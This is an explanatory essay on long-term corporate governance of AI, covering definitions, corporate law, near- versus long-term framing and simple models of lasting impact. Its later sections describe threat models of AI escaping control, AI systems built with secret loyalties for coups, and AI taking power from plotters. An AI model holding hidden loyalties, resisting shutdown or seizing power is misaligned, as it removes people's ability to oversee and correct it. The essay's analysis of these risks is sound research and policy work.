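# Long-term corporate governance of AI: what the term means and how company governance could affect the far future

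## The meaning of the term

Long-term corporate governance of AI is the governance of any "corporate development and deployment of AI that could affect the long-term future". Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and Jonas Schuett, then at the Legal Priorities Project, gave this definition in 2021. The term combines two older subjects. Corporate governance deals with who runs companies and who can hold them to account. AI governance deals with the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

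### The definition in parts

"Corporate" refers to companies, as opposed to universities, governments and nonprofits. In 2020 GCRI found 72 active projects that aimed at artificial general intelligence (explained below). Corporations ran 45 of them, so the term covers most of them, but academic institutions ran 15, nonprofits six and governments three.

"Development and deployment" covers the whole life of an AI system. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) divide it into four phases: research and design, testing, putting the system into production, and operating it while monitoring the results. They add that an effort to improve governance affects actual AI systems only if it affects at least one of these phases.

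"Could affect" is the loosest part of the definition. Almost any large decision at a large company could conceivably affect the far future, so if a bare possibility were enough, the term would exclude nothing. It probably makes more sense to require a chance big enough to bear on what the company should do, but Baum and Schuett set no threshold. The definition is also unclear about whether the AI or its governance has to affect the future, as is GCRI's shorter version, "the corporate governance of AI that could affect the long-term future". Baum and Schuett's further remarks include both cases. Suppose a company adopts an unusual voting structure while its products are still trivial, and other companies copy the structure for generations. The structure counts because it might affect the far future, even though the products don't.

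The "long-term future" means outcomes over millions, billions or even trillions of years, above all the course of human civilisation. (Most writing about companies uses "long-term" for far shorter spans.)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, though definitions vary by author. A system that could learn accountancy, plan an experiment and draft a contract about as well as a capable person would come close, but a program that beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else is not AGI. People who think about AI and the far future tend to concentrate on AGI because they expect it to have the largest effects. However, the definition of long-term corporate governance of AI is not limited to AGI. Baum and Schuett point out that AGI may arrive within decades or centuries, which is soon on a scale of millions of years, and they include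 any earlier AI that could affect the far future.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. The usual argument is that a person's welfare does not count for less because she lives later, that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and that some present actions can change how those lives go in a direction we can foresee. Many critics dispute the last claim, since it is hard to name anything that someone in the year 1000 could have done to steer the present on purpose. Others reject the first and hold that we owe more to people now living. Baum and Schuett wrote mainly for readers in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and in which longtermism is common. But one can use their term without sharing the view, because whether a company's decision could affect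 the far future is a question about causes, separate from how much anyone should care.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

Founders create a company by filing a charter (also called a certificate of incorporation) with a state. The law then treats the company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and sue. People who invest money in it receive shares, and these shareholders elect the directors who form the board.

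The state of Delaware supplies much of the American law on corporate governance. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Founders who want an unusual arrangement use that exception. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the board sets long-term plans and hires and fires the executives, who run the company from day to day. Shareholders are mostly uninvolved, but they vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter.

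This creates what economists call an agency problem, because the people who make the decisions are spending other people's money. *The Basic Corporate Law Problem & Solutions*, an online textbook from Open Casebook, describes two main protections that American law offers shareholders. One is the vote. Each share carries one vote by default, but a company's charter can create classes of shares with different voting rights. Suppose a founder and two other people own 50 shares each, and the founder's shares carry ten votes each while the others carry one. The founder then has 500 of the 600 votes and controls the company with a third of the shares. Lawyers call such powers control rights, as distinct from a right to profits.

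The other protection is fiduciary duty, which directors and managers owe to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them not to put their own interests first. Shareholders can sue to enforce both. Delaware's courts rarely second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith.

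### The four elements

Baum and Schuett list four important elements of corporate governance. The same list appears in Cihon, Schuett and Baum.

The first element of corporate governance is legal status. If a baker incorporates her bakery and the business fails, she will normally keep her house, because the debts belong to the company. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders to pay when it published its charter in 2018. By 2021 it also had a for-profit part, with Microsoft as a partner.

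Corporate governance also includes the relationship between investors and executives. When profits fall at a supermarket chain, its shareholders may elect new directors, who dismiss the chief executive. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, a group of investors asked for a board committee to oversee risks to society. The attempt failed, partly because it lacked the support of the founders, who held most of the votes without owning most of the shares.

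Information flows include those within the company and those between the company and outsiders. At an airline, for example, a mechanic's fault report may or may not reach the person who decides whether the plane flies. Information left Google in 2018 when someone, probably a Google worker, told the news site Gizmodo about Project Maven, the company's work on sorting drone video for the US Department of Defense. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project, and management later announced that Google would leave it.

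Operational decisions are the ordinary choices people make throughout a company, such as how many days a restaurant keeps its chicken. A less ordinary example is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to release the language model GPT-2 in stages, reviewing the effects of earlier releases before deciding on the next.

The elements overlap. OpenAI's account of the staged release referred back to its charter, so a founding document bore on an operational choice.

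### Wide and narrow senses

Lawyers often use "corporate governance" in a much narrower sense. In Britain, the Cadbury Committee defined it in 1992 as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled". Boards governed the companies, and shareholders appointed the directors and auditors. The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) repeats that definition and affirms that it still holds. The usual approach in American litigation is similarly narrow. Gilson, Friedland and colleagues write in *A Broader Perspective on Corporate Governance in Litigation* that disputes mostly build on the state's statute, the company's founding documents and the duties that judges impose on directors and officers, and they find this picture badly incomplete.

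Ronald Gilson, a law professor at Stanford and Columbia, had argued the same at more length in *From Corporate Law to Corporate Governance* (2016). He describes governance as the company's operating system, of which formal law is a small part. The rest consists of reporting lines, pay, internal controls, and the routines that bring information to someone able to judge it. Cihon, Schuett and Baum cite the essay for their four elements.

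Baum and Schuett also count government regulation of companies as corporate governance. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023), an international standard, instead describes corporate governance as relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and stakeholders (workers, customers, suppliers and others), and treats legislation and regulation as part of the framework around those relationships. Open Casebook likewise separates corporate law from employment and consumer law, which protect people other than shareholders by different means. Gilson acknowledges that the boundary moves. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, for example, Congress made some voluntary internal controls legally mandatory.

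If the wide definition counts every law that binds an AI company as corporate governance, then it is nearly trivial that corporate governance matters, and nobody can compare corporate governance with public policy, because it includes much of that policy. Baum and Schuett partly concede this when they call public policy one way to improve corporate governance.

The right sense of the term depends on the claim. A claim that a company's legal form, or a trust with the right to elect directors, protects future people needs the narrow sense, and the evidence for it has to come from charters, statutes, votes and court rulings. Claims about whistleblowers, safety reports or a halted training run need Gilson's wider sense, because corporate statutes settle few of these matters. A claim about the routes from a company to the far future can safely use the widest sense. But a claim about how much freedom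 governments and rivals leave a company needs a sense that excludes regulation, so that the company's governance can be compared with the outside constraints on it. A claim about how long a rule lasts should specify the kind of rule, because changing a charter normally takes a shareholder vote, while managers can quickly rewrite an internal policy.

### Hard cases

A nonprofit that controls an AI company, as OpenAI's did in 2021, falls within the term in both senses, because the company develops the AI and whoever appoints the company's board governs that development. A nonprofit laboratory with no company under it is harder to classify. GCRI's survey counted such laboratories separately from corporations, which suggests that they fall outside the term, even though they may have a board and face the same decisions about release.

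*A state-owned developer* falls within the term if it is legally a company, but a ministry's own laboratory does not. The narrow sense depends on keeping the roles of shareholder and regulator apart, and the state holds both roles in a state-owned company. The OECD has separate guidelines for state-owned enterprises.

"Deployment" covers companies that only use AI. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applications operates and monitors an AI system, which is the last of the four phases. Most such uses would not meet any reasonable reading of "could affect the long-term future", but a contractor that put a purchased model in charge of weapons might.

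A cloud supplier that rents out computers for training neither develops nor deploys the model, so on a strict reading the term does not cover the supplier's own board. In the wide sense, the supplier still matters as an influence on the developer, because Cihon, Schuett and Baum count suppliers among the partners who can use contracts to put pressure on a company. The narrow sense excludes the supplier unless it also owns shares in the developer. One firm can have both roles. In 2021, Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and also did its own research toward AGI.

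The term does not cover boards' use of AI to run companies, although the wording could be read that way. Directors who have a chatbot summarise their board papers are using AI for governance, whatever their company sells. An AI developer whose board let a model decide whether to release its successor would be both using AI for governance and governing AI.

### Who can change a company's conduct

Cihon, Schuett and Baum list nine types of people and organizations that can change how a company handles AI. They place management, workers and investors inside the company and the other six types outside it. The cases below come from their work.

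| Actor | Main means | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Sets policies, reviews and culture | OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages |
| Workers | Design systems; press management | Google staff signed the letter against Project Maven |
| Investors | Vote, replace directors, sell shares, sue | Amazon shareholders tried and failed to stop face-recognition sales to government agencies |
| Partners and competitors | Contract terms; rivalry and example | IBM stopped selling face recognition to police in 2020; Amazon and Microsoft soon did too |
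| Industry consortia | Share good practice; write standards | The Partnership on AI advised Salesforce on releasing a language model |
| Nonprofits | Research and campaign | The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's sales |
| The public | Buys or refuses products; votes; protests | Critics of Google Glass helped end its sale to the general public |
| The media | Investigate and publicise | Gizmodo reported on Project Maven |
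| Governments | Regulate, tax, buy and inform | San Francisco and Boston banned police use of face recognition |

These powers are far from equal. The three authors think management is perhaps the most important type, and GCRI's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), a short summary of the paper with the same title, agrees that managers are often especially influential. Neither the paper nor the summary ranks specific measures by effectiveness. Several of the cases are failures, or successes with more than one possible cause. About 6,000 Amazon employees asked the company to stop using AI for oil extraction, but it continued. Activist investors launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats. The US Federal Trade Commission settled with Facebook over privacy that year for $5 billion, compared with the company's yearly profit of nearly $18.5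 billion.

The paper is also about the public interest in general. Its evidence comes from face recognition, drone video and other issues of its time, and it includes future generations only as people whose interests are part of the public interest, since they cannot influence a company. This limits how much of it applies to the long-term case. The public and the media have the most influence after a product is released, when they can see it, but Cihon, Schuett and Baum suspect that advanced forms of AI may first appear in a company's basic research, which outsiders see least.

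## How long-term and near-term governance differ

Near-term corporate governance of AI is company governance aimed at effects that people feel now or within a few years, and that nobody expects to shape the far future. Long-term governance does not necessarily deal with later and more advanced AI. "Long-term" can describe at least four things, and Baum and Schuett's definition depends on only one of them.

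### Four senses of "long-term"

"Long-term" can refer to *when engineers build the AI*, which would include a system due in 2060 but not one on sale today. It can also refer to *how capable the AI is*, as when people call AGI "long-term AI" regardless of when it arrives. It can also mean *how long the effects last* or *when people do the governing*, since a board can write a rule this year or leave the problem to its successors.

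AI is often near-term in one of these senses and long-term in another. The American B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s, and the US plans to fly it through the 2050s. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Baum imagines engineers fitting it with present-day AI that stays in place for decades, much as some American nuclear weapons systems still ran on 1970s floppy disks in 2016. That AI would be near-term in date and capability but would have a very long working life. If AGI arrived next year, it would be near-term in date but long-term in capability.

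A system can be in use for a long time without having long-lasting effects. For example, a bomber's software could run for forty years and have no detectable effects five hundred years from now.

Baum and Schuett's definition depends only on effects, so it doesn't matter when the AI is built or when it is governed. A model on sale today qualifies if it could help someone cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and a company charter clause signed today can qualify too. But an AGI built in 2060 would not qualify if it had no lasting effects. More capable AI is more likely to have lasting effects, so capability is still evidence that an AI qualifies.

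### The investor's sense

In finance, "long-term" usually means years instead of quarters. A pension fund that expects to hold its shares for 20 years may want a company to spend heavily on research even though this lowers the current quarter's profit. People call such investors patient and often assume they are good for future generations.

Investors give little weight to money in the distant future because money in hand could earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a dollar due in 20 years is worth about 26 cents today, and a dollar due in 100 years is worth about a tenth of a cent. A $1 billion loss a century from now would therefore count as about $1.15 million today. That figure covers only the company's own loss, and most harm to people in the far future would never appear in its accounts.

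A patient investor may want the company to move faster if they expect being first to build a powerful system to bring two decades of profit. An impatient investor who blocks an expensive training run to protect this year's dividend might unintentionally benefit future people. Some investors do care about the far future, but for reasons other than patience.

### Where the far future begins

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers on AI and society used the two labels. They found two clusters of issues. "Near-term" issues tend to arise now or soon, from current systems, and to have mostly immediate consequences. "Long-term" issues tend to arise far in the future, from much more advanced AI, and to carry severe risks with very lasting consequences. Each label therefore bundles several properties, and the two authors separate four of them:

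- *capabilities*: whether the AI is current or much more advanced;
- *impacts*: whether the effects are immediate or much further in the future;
- *certainty*: whether people understand the issue well or have to speculate;
- *extremity*: whether to consider effects of every size or mainly very large ones.

All four are matters of degree. Certainty and extremity have little to do with time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as people's reasons for choosing one kind of work over another.

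Confusing the different senses of "near-term" and "long-term" causes misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. The labels can also hide questions about the lasting effects of AI that already exists. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this area and placed much of their own work near it. Much of long-term corporate governance also belongs in this area, since companies mostly make decisions about systems they have or will soon have.

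Baum and Schuett set no date at which the far future begins. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) follow the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in defining it as everything from some surprisingly distant time onwards, "say, 100 years" after the decision to develop or deploy the AI. This is compatible with Baum and Schuett's millions or billions of years, because they were describing how far the far future extends after it starts.

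The 100-year threshold is too easy to meet on its own, since a company's headquarters might stand for 120 years without affecting the course of civilisation. Clarke and Whittlestone therefore look for four kinds of effect. AI could change the chance of a global catastrophe, of human extinction, or of lock-in, in which an important feature of the world becomes so stable that it is very unlikely to be reversed. It could also cause another "trajectory change", a persistent difference in how good the world is at every later point, such as the end of all disease.

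Effects that only speed up progress do not count as long-term. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether he made a lasting difference by inventing it. The same doubt applies to a company that releases a product six months before its rivals.

### Five cases

Under this approach, a case belongs to long-term governance if a company's decision could plausibly have one of those four effects. The cases below are hypothetical.

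| Case | AI involved | How long the effects could last | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Narrow, already in use | The applicants' lives | Near-term |
| Chatbot that harms minors | More general, already in use | The lives of victims and families | Near-term |
| Theft of model weights | An existing model | Months, or permanently if the model is dangerous enough | Long-term for the most capable models |
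| Release of a model with dangerous capabilities | A new model | Permanently, if it leads to a large enough catastrophe | Long-term |
| Change to a company's charter | Perhaps none yet | Depends on the clause | Long-term if it shifts control or purpose |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and it ranks women below equally qualified men. Some of the women miss out on jobs and may have lower incomes into old age. But the seller can correct the software, and employers can stop using it. The best argument for calling this a long-term case is that such harms accumulate. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Clarke and Whittlestone describe one way this could happen, in which the rich and powerful keep collecting the benefits of AI, the poor bear more of the harm, and the cycle gets harder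 to break. That is possible, but the cycle involves an entire economy, and one seller fixing its product would barely change it. The case would count as long-term if a single model screened applicants for most employers and later models were trained on its rankings.

A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself can cause an irreversible death. This is still a near-term case, though no less urgent, because "long-term" refers to effects on the course of civilisation rather than how permanent a harm is. The company's response might still belong to long-term governance. Giving a safety committee the power to withdraw any current or future product would be an example.

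A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Thieves who copy them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Theft of an ordinary model isn't a matter for long-term governance, since the model may be obsolete within a couple of years. But Clarke and Whittlestone also consider a group that controls AI far more powerful than anyone else's, uses it to dominate the world, and keeps power by using AI to find and suppress opponents. If a stolen model made that possible, it wouldn't need to stay ahead of other models for long. Theft of a frontier developer's best model therefore belongs to long-term governance once such a use is plausible.

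Suppose tests show that a model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen, and the company releases the model anyway. The definition only requires that the release *could* change the far future, and a pandemic that killed everyone certainly would. Other catastrophes may not. Europe recovered from the Black Death, so the effects of even a terrible pandemic might fade over centuries. But even a small chance of extinction is relevant to whether the company should release the model.

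Whether a charter amendment counts as long-term governance depends on what it changes. Changing the company's name does not count, but removing an outside trust's right to elect directors may if the company could later build AI with lasting effects, because different people would then decide what to do with that AI. A charter clause can affect the far future even if no charter survives for thousands of years, because it only has to be in force when the company makes a decision whose effects last that long. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* gives the United Nations Security Council as an example of a durable institution, and even its five permanent members have held their seats only since 1945.

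### Victims, lawsuits, feedback and success

A biased hiring tool harms living people, who can complain. In the long-term cases, most of the people affected do not exist yet, so they can't refuse a product or campaign against it. But a pandemic or a seizure of power would harm people alive today first, so even a company that cared nothing for future generations would have strong reasons to prevent either.

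Lawsuits are also better suited to near-term harms. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination, and parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death can sue its developer, whether or not they are likely to win. But people who have not yet been born cannot sue on their own behalf. Courts also award damages mostly after the harm has happened, and after human extinction nobody would be left to receive them.

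Companies get faster and more direct feedback on near-term governance than on long-term governance. A company can run its hiring tool on last year's applications and see by the next day whom it rejects. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes near-term work as somewhat reactive, since people recognised algorithmic bias and data privacy as serious problems after highly publicised mistakes, such as racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole. Long-term risks are more abstract, and according to the essay it is hard to see how they should guide decisions today. The essay connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people can't easily predict a technology's effects before it is well developed, and once the effects are apparent it is often too late to change them. A company can still learn from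 dangerous-capability tests, attempted break-ins and whether managers kept to a rule when it became expensive, but these provide only indirect evidence about the far future.

This makes success in long-term governance hard to recognise. If the hiring tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women, the company can try to close the gap and check next month whether it has. Suppose instead that better governance cuts the chance that a company causes a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. That would be an enormous achievement, but there would most likely be no catastrophe under either kind of governance, so an observer would learn almost nothing from the outcome about which kind the company had. A company can therefore claim to protect future generations with little risk of being proved wrong, and outsiders have to judge the claim by the company's rules and conduct.

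### Is the split useful?

Many researchers think the distinction does more harm than good. Some complain that it divides people who should be allies. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they wasted energy arguing with each other.

Later studies measured a related division, between research on AI ethics (fairness, accountability and present harms) and research on AI safety (robustness, control and catastrophic risk). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model classify 3,555 papers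 and checked some of its judgments by hand. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", meaning that the paper neither engages seriously with the other field nor combines the two fields' concerns, and found only 59 papers that did both.

These figures probably exaggerate the hostility. A paper on how a vision system copes with noisy images counts as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss racial justice. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, and by Roytburg and Miller's keyword count, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Neither study shows that the labels caused the separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in the separation, since separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry.

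Baum proposed a different dividing line, between "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake. He argued that presentists and futurists who care about society belong on the same side. He suggested that they work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work, pursue technical research that makes any AI safer, and build up expertise and institutions in government. In many cases, he advised starting with near-term issures, because AI researchers and officials already care about them. Norms and institutions formed around today's AI might then still be in place when more advanced systems arrive.

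This is sensible, but it depends on the norms lasting. Baum's evidence is an analogy with norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which built up over generations and did not have to survive inside a company with a financial incentive to abandon them. The proposal also gives no guidance for when the two aims compete for the same money or staff.

That competition is the basis of another complaint, that concern for the far future draws attention away from present harm. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called warnings about superintelligent machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as racial and sexual discrimination. Baum found it ironic that some people fight racial bias because they believe all people count equally, while others, on the same principle, set it aside for the sake of the far larger number of people who may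 live later.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the complaint with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. One experiment found a drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in how serious people thought the immediate harms would be. The drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger follow-up did not reproduce it.

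The public can apparently worry about long-term and near-term risks at once, but a company's safety team may not be able to work on both. Ten engineers who spend a month testing whether a model can help make a pathogen can't spend that month protecting children from a chatbot. Crawford's objection still applies to budgets, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. But abolishing the label would not give a company more engineers, and if the company reports the two kinds of work separately, outsiders can see which work it chose to neglect.

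The last objection to separating long-term from near-term governance is that the same measures often serve both. Better security protects customers' private data as well as model weights. Employees can use the same channel to report a biased product or a dangerous one. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* adds that the conflict between profit and the public interest arises for AI in every period, and warns that AI companies might resist regulation as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. People can also agree on a measure while disagreeing about the theory behind it. *Bridging the gap*, by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, recommends this approach for AI policy, borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, one director could vote for incident reporting to protect today's users, and another to protect people in the year 3000.

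Long-term and near-term governance overlap a lot, but not completely. An audit for bias won't reveal whether a model can help design a pathogen. A safeguard on a hiring tool can lapse when the company retires the tool, but a limit on who controls the company has to be in force at some unknown later date. Sometimes the two aims conflict. If a company publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can examine it for bias much more thoroughly, but anyone can also remove its safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers discuss models with published weights mainly in connection with accountability, and safety papers mainly in connection with misuse.

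It therefore seems best to apply the distinction to particular decisions rather than to people or departments. This fits Prunkl and Whittlestone's recommendation that anyone who uses the labels should specify whether they mean the AI's capabilities or its impacts. A board deciding whether to publish a model's weights would then have to compare the bias that outsiders might find this year with the chance of irreversible misuse.

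## How a company's decision can affect the far future

A company's governance can affect the far future only through a chain of causes. A governance arrangement, such as a rule or a right to vote, changes a decision, which changes an AI system or how people use it. That change then has a lasting effect on the world.

Suppose a company's charter lets a safety committee block the release of a model. Tests show that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the committee blocks its release against the chief executive's wishes. This prevents an attack that would have killed everyone, and civilisation continues for a million years.

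Any step could have failed. The chief executive might have backed down without the committee. Thieves might have stolen the model anyway, or another company might have released an equally dangerous one a month later. The attacker might have botched the work. A nuclear war might have ended civilisation the following year. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones worked, the whole chain would have a 1 in 16 chance of working.

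### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides the value an event adds to the world into three factors. *Significance* is the average value per year of the state of affairs the event brings about. *Persistence* is how long that state of affairs lasts. *Contingency* is the share of that time during which the state of affairs would not have existed without the event. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, has persisted for about 150 years but has little significance.

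Suppose a company adopts a safety standard that lasts for 40 years, and its rivals would otherwise have introduced the same standard ten years later. The standard's persistence is 40 years, and its contingency is a quarter, because it would have been in force for 30 of those years anyway. If the standard does V worth of good per year, the company's decision added V × 40 × 1/4, or 10V.

### A simple model

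The same idea gives a rough formula for the expected effect of a company's decision on the world:

expected effect = q × d × V / r

- *q* is the chance that this company's decision is pivotal, meaning that other companies or governments would not settle the outcome regardless of what it did.
- *d* is how much the decision changes the probability of the outcome if it is pivotal.
- *V* is the value per year of having this outcome instead of the alternative.
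- *r* is the reversal rate, the chance per year that something undoes the effect or that other causes overtake it.

Dividing by r is the same as multiplying by the average number of years that the effect lasts. The effect is present in the first year. It is still present in the second year with probability 1 − r, in the third with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of years is therefore

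S = 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying the series by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, so (1 − r)S = S − 1. This simplifies to rS = 1, so S = 1/r.

As an invented example, suppose the committee's veto raises the chance that the company withholds the dangerous model from 60% to 80%, and withholding it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points. Then d is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. If there is a 20% chance that nobody else would release a similar model, q is 0.2 and the expected effect is 0.002 × V / r, which depends heavily on r.

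| Reversal rate per year | Average duration | Expected effect | Share of the effect after the first 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.04V | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 2V | 90% |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 2,000V | 99.99% |

With a reversal rate of 0.05, the veto is worth about two weeks of the better outcome. With a rate of 0.000001, it is worth 2,000 years, or 50,000 times as much. Even if d were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the more lasting outcome would still count for more, since 0.2 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000 × V is 0.2V. This is why people who care about the far future concentrate on outcomes that are very hard to reverse, even unlikely ones.

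However, this only works if the future isn't discounted the way an investor would discount it. At a discount rate of 7% a year, an outcome lasting a million years would count as about 15 years and one lasting 20 years as about 11, so the difference almost disappears.

Nobody knows the true value of r for these outcomes, and averaging the possible values gives the wrong expected effect. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 0.05 and a 1% chance that it is 0.000001. The average rate is about 0.05, which would imply that the effect lasts about 20 years. But the expected effect depends on the average *duration*, which is about 10,020 years, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. MacAskill and colleagues warn more generally that the expected value of a product usually isn't the product of the expected values.

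### What the model leaves out

The model treats V as constant, although a civilisation that spread through space might become more valuable every century. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023), uses a more elaborate model that allows for this. Tarsney compared two ways to spend $1 million, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. Public health programmes in developing countries would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers.

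Tarsney's equivalent of r is the rate of "exogenous nullifying events", which wipe out the difference that the research made. If the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time, the research is the better choice when these events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years (0.000135 times a year). This threshold doesn't apply to the simple formula, because with cubic growth the total is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r, so halving r makes the total 16 times larger.

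The model also treats r as constant, but a regime may become harder to remove the longer it lasts. It includes only one outcome, although delaying an AI model could affect the chance of a pandemic, the company's income and its rivals' plans. It also assumes that everyone agrees on V. If extinction were painless, some people would see the absence of future generations as an immense loss, and others would see no loss, because nobody would exist to suffer from it.

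Finally, the formula assumes that the decision helps. The last part of this section deals with the chance that it does harm instead.

### Extinction and loss of control

The most familiar route to the far future is a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people. A company could contribute to extinction by releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen. It could contribute to a loss of control by building AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended and become too powerful to switch off. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, warns that people could lose power permanently if companies build ever more capable and numerous systems without learning how to control their goals. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

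Extinction seems to have a reversal rate of zero. But preventing extinction only makes a difference until something else would have killed everyone. If all other causes together had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, preventing extinction now would give humanity another 1,000 years on average. Gaining a million years would require the other risks to become very small too.

Another reason for a lower estimate is that a different civilisation might replace humanity after extinction, as MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, extinction would leave the region empty a quarter of the time, so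 preventing extinction would be worth 75% less, assuming the replacements were as good as humanity. Both chances are guesses about evolution and aliens that nobody can check.

The weakest step in the argument about extinction is probably the one from a dangerous model to everyone's death. Killing the last few thousand people in remote places is much harder than killing most of humanity, and there is no past case from which to estimate how likely it is.

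The weakest step in the argument about loss of control is the claim about the outcome's value. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that one therefore has to believe that their civilisation would be worse than ours, as well as that some civilisation is better than none. This is plausible, since their goals would have come about by accident, but sceptics about the far future distrust such judgements about the quality of a distant civilisation.

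### Seizure of power by a few people

AI could also obey its controllers perfectly and help them take over a country. Rulers and plotters have always needed other people's help. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that many regimes fell because their own soldiers or security forces launched a coup or declined to stop one. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, those people could no longer stop a takeover by refusing to help.

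*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him or her. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that a government or an army later uses. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

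The leaders of an AI company are well placed to do all of these. They decide how the company trains its models, and they can use a new model before outsiders know it exists. Letting the chief executive retrain a model in private therefore creates a risk that requiring two independent approvals would avoid. Even if its leaders are honest, a company needs to know whether an engineer could retrain a model in private.

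A comment on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup could also lead to loss of control. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use people to keep it in check, which could make it very easy for AI with its own goals to take power instead.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from controlling a company's AI to controlling a state. A government can send police to the data centre or cut off its electricity, so the plotters would need to act in secret, have help inside the state, or wait until the army relied on their systems.

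To affect the far future, a successful coup would also have to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies, which would neither age nor disagree with him. But most dictatorships may end for reasons other than old age. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. A permanent dictatorship would therefore depend mainly on having loyal AI forces and no strong foreign enemies.

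### Lock-in of values or institutions

A group could fix society's course for a very long time without seizing power illegally. For example, several governments could agree on a constitution and build AI to enforce it. In MacAskill's description of how this might work, the governments train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. They put the AGI in charge of AI soldiers and police, and they store copies of its weights in many places. As the working systems learn and change, officials restart the original copy to check that the newer ones still follow the constitution. He compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

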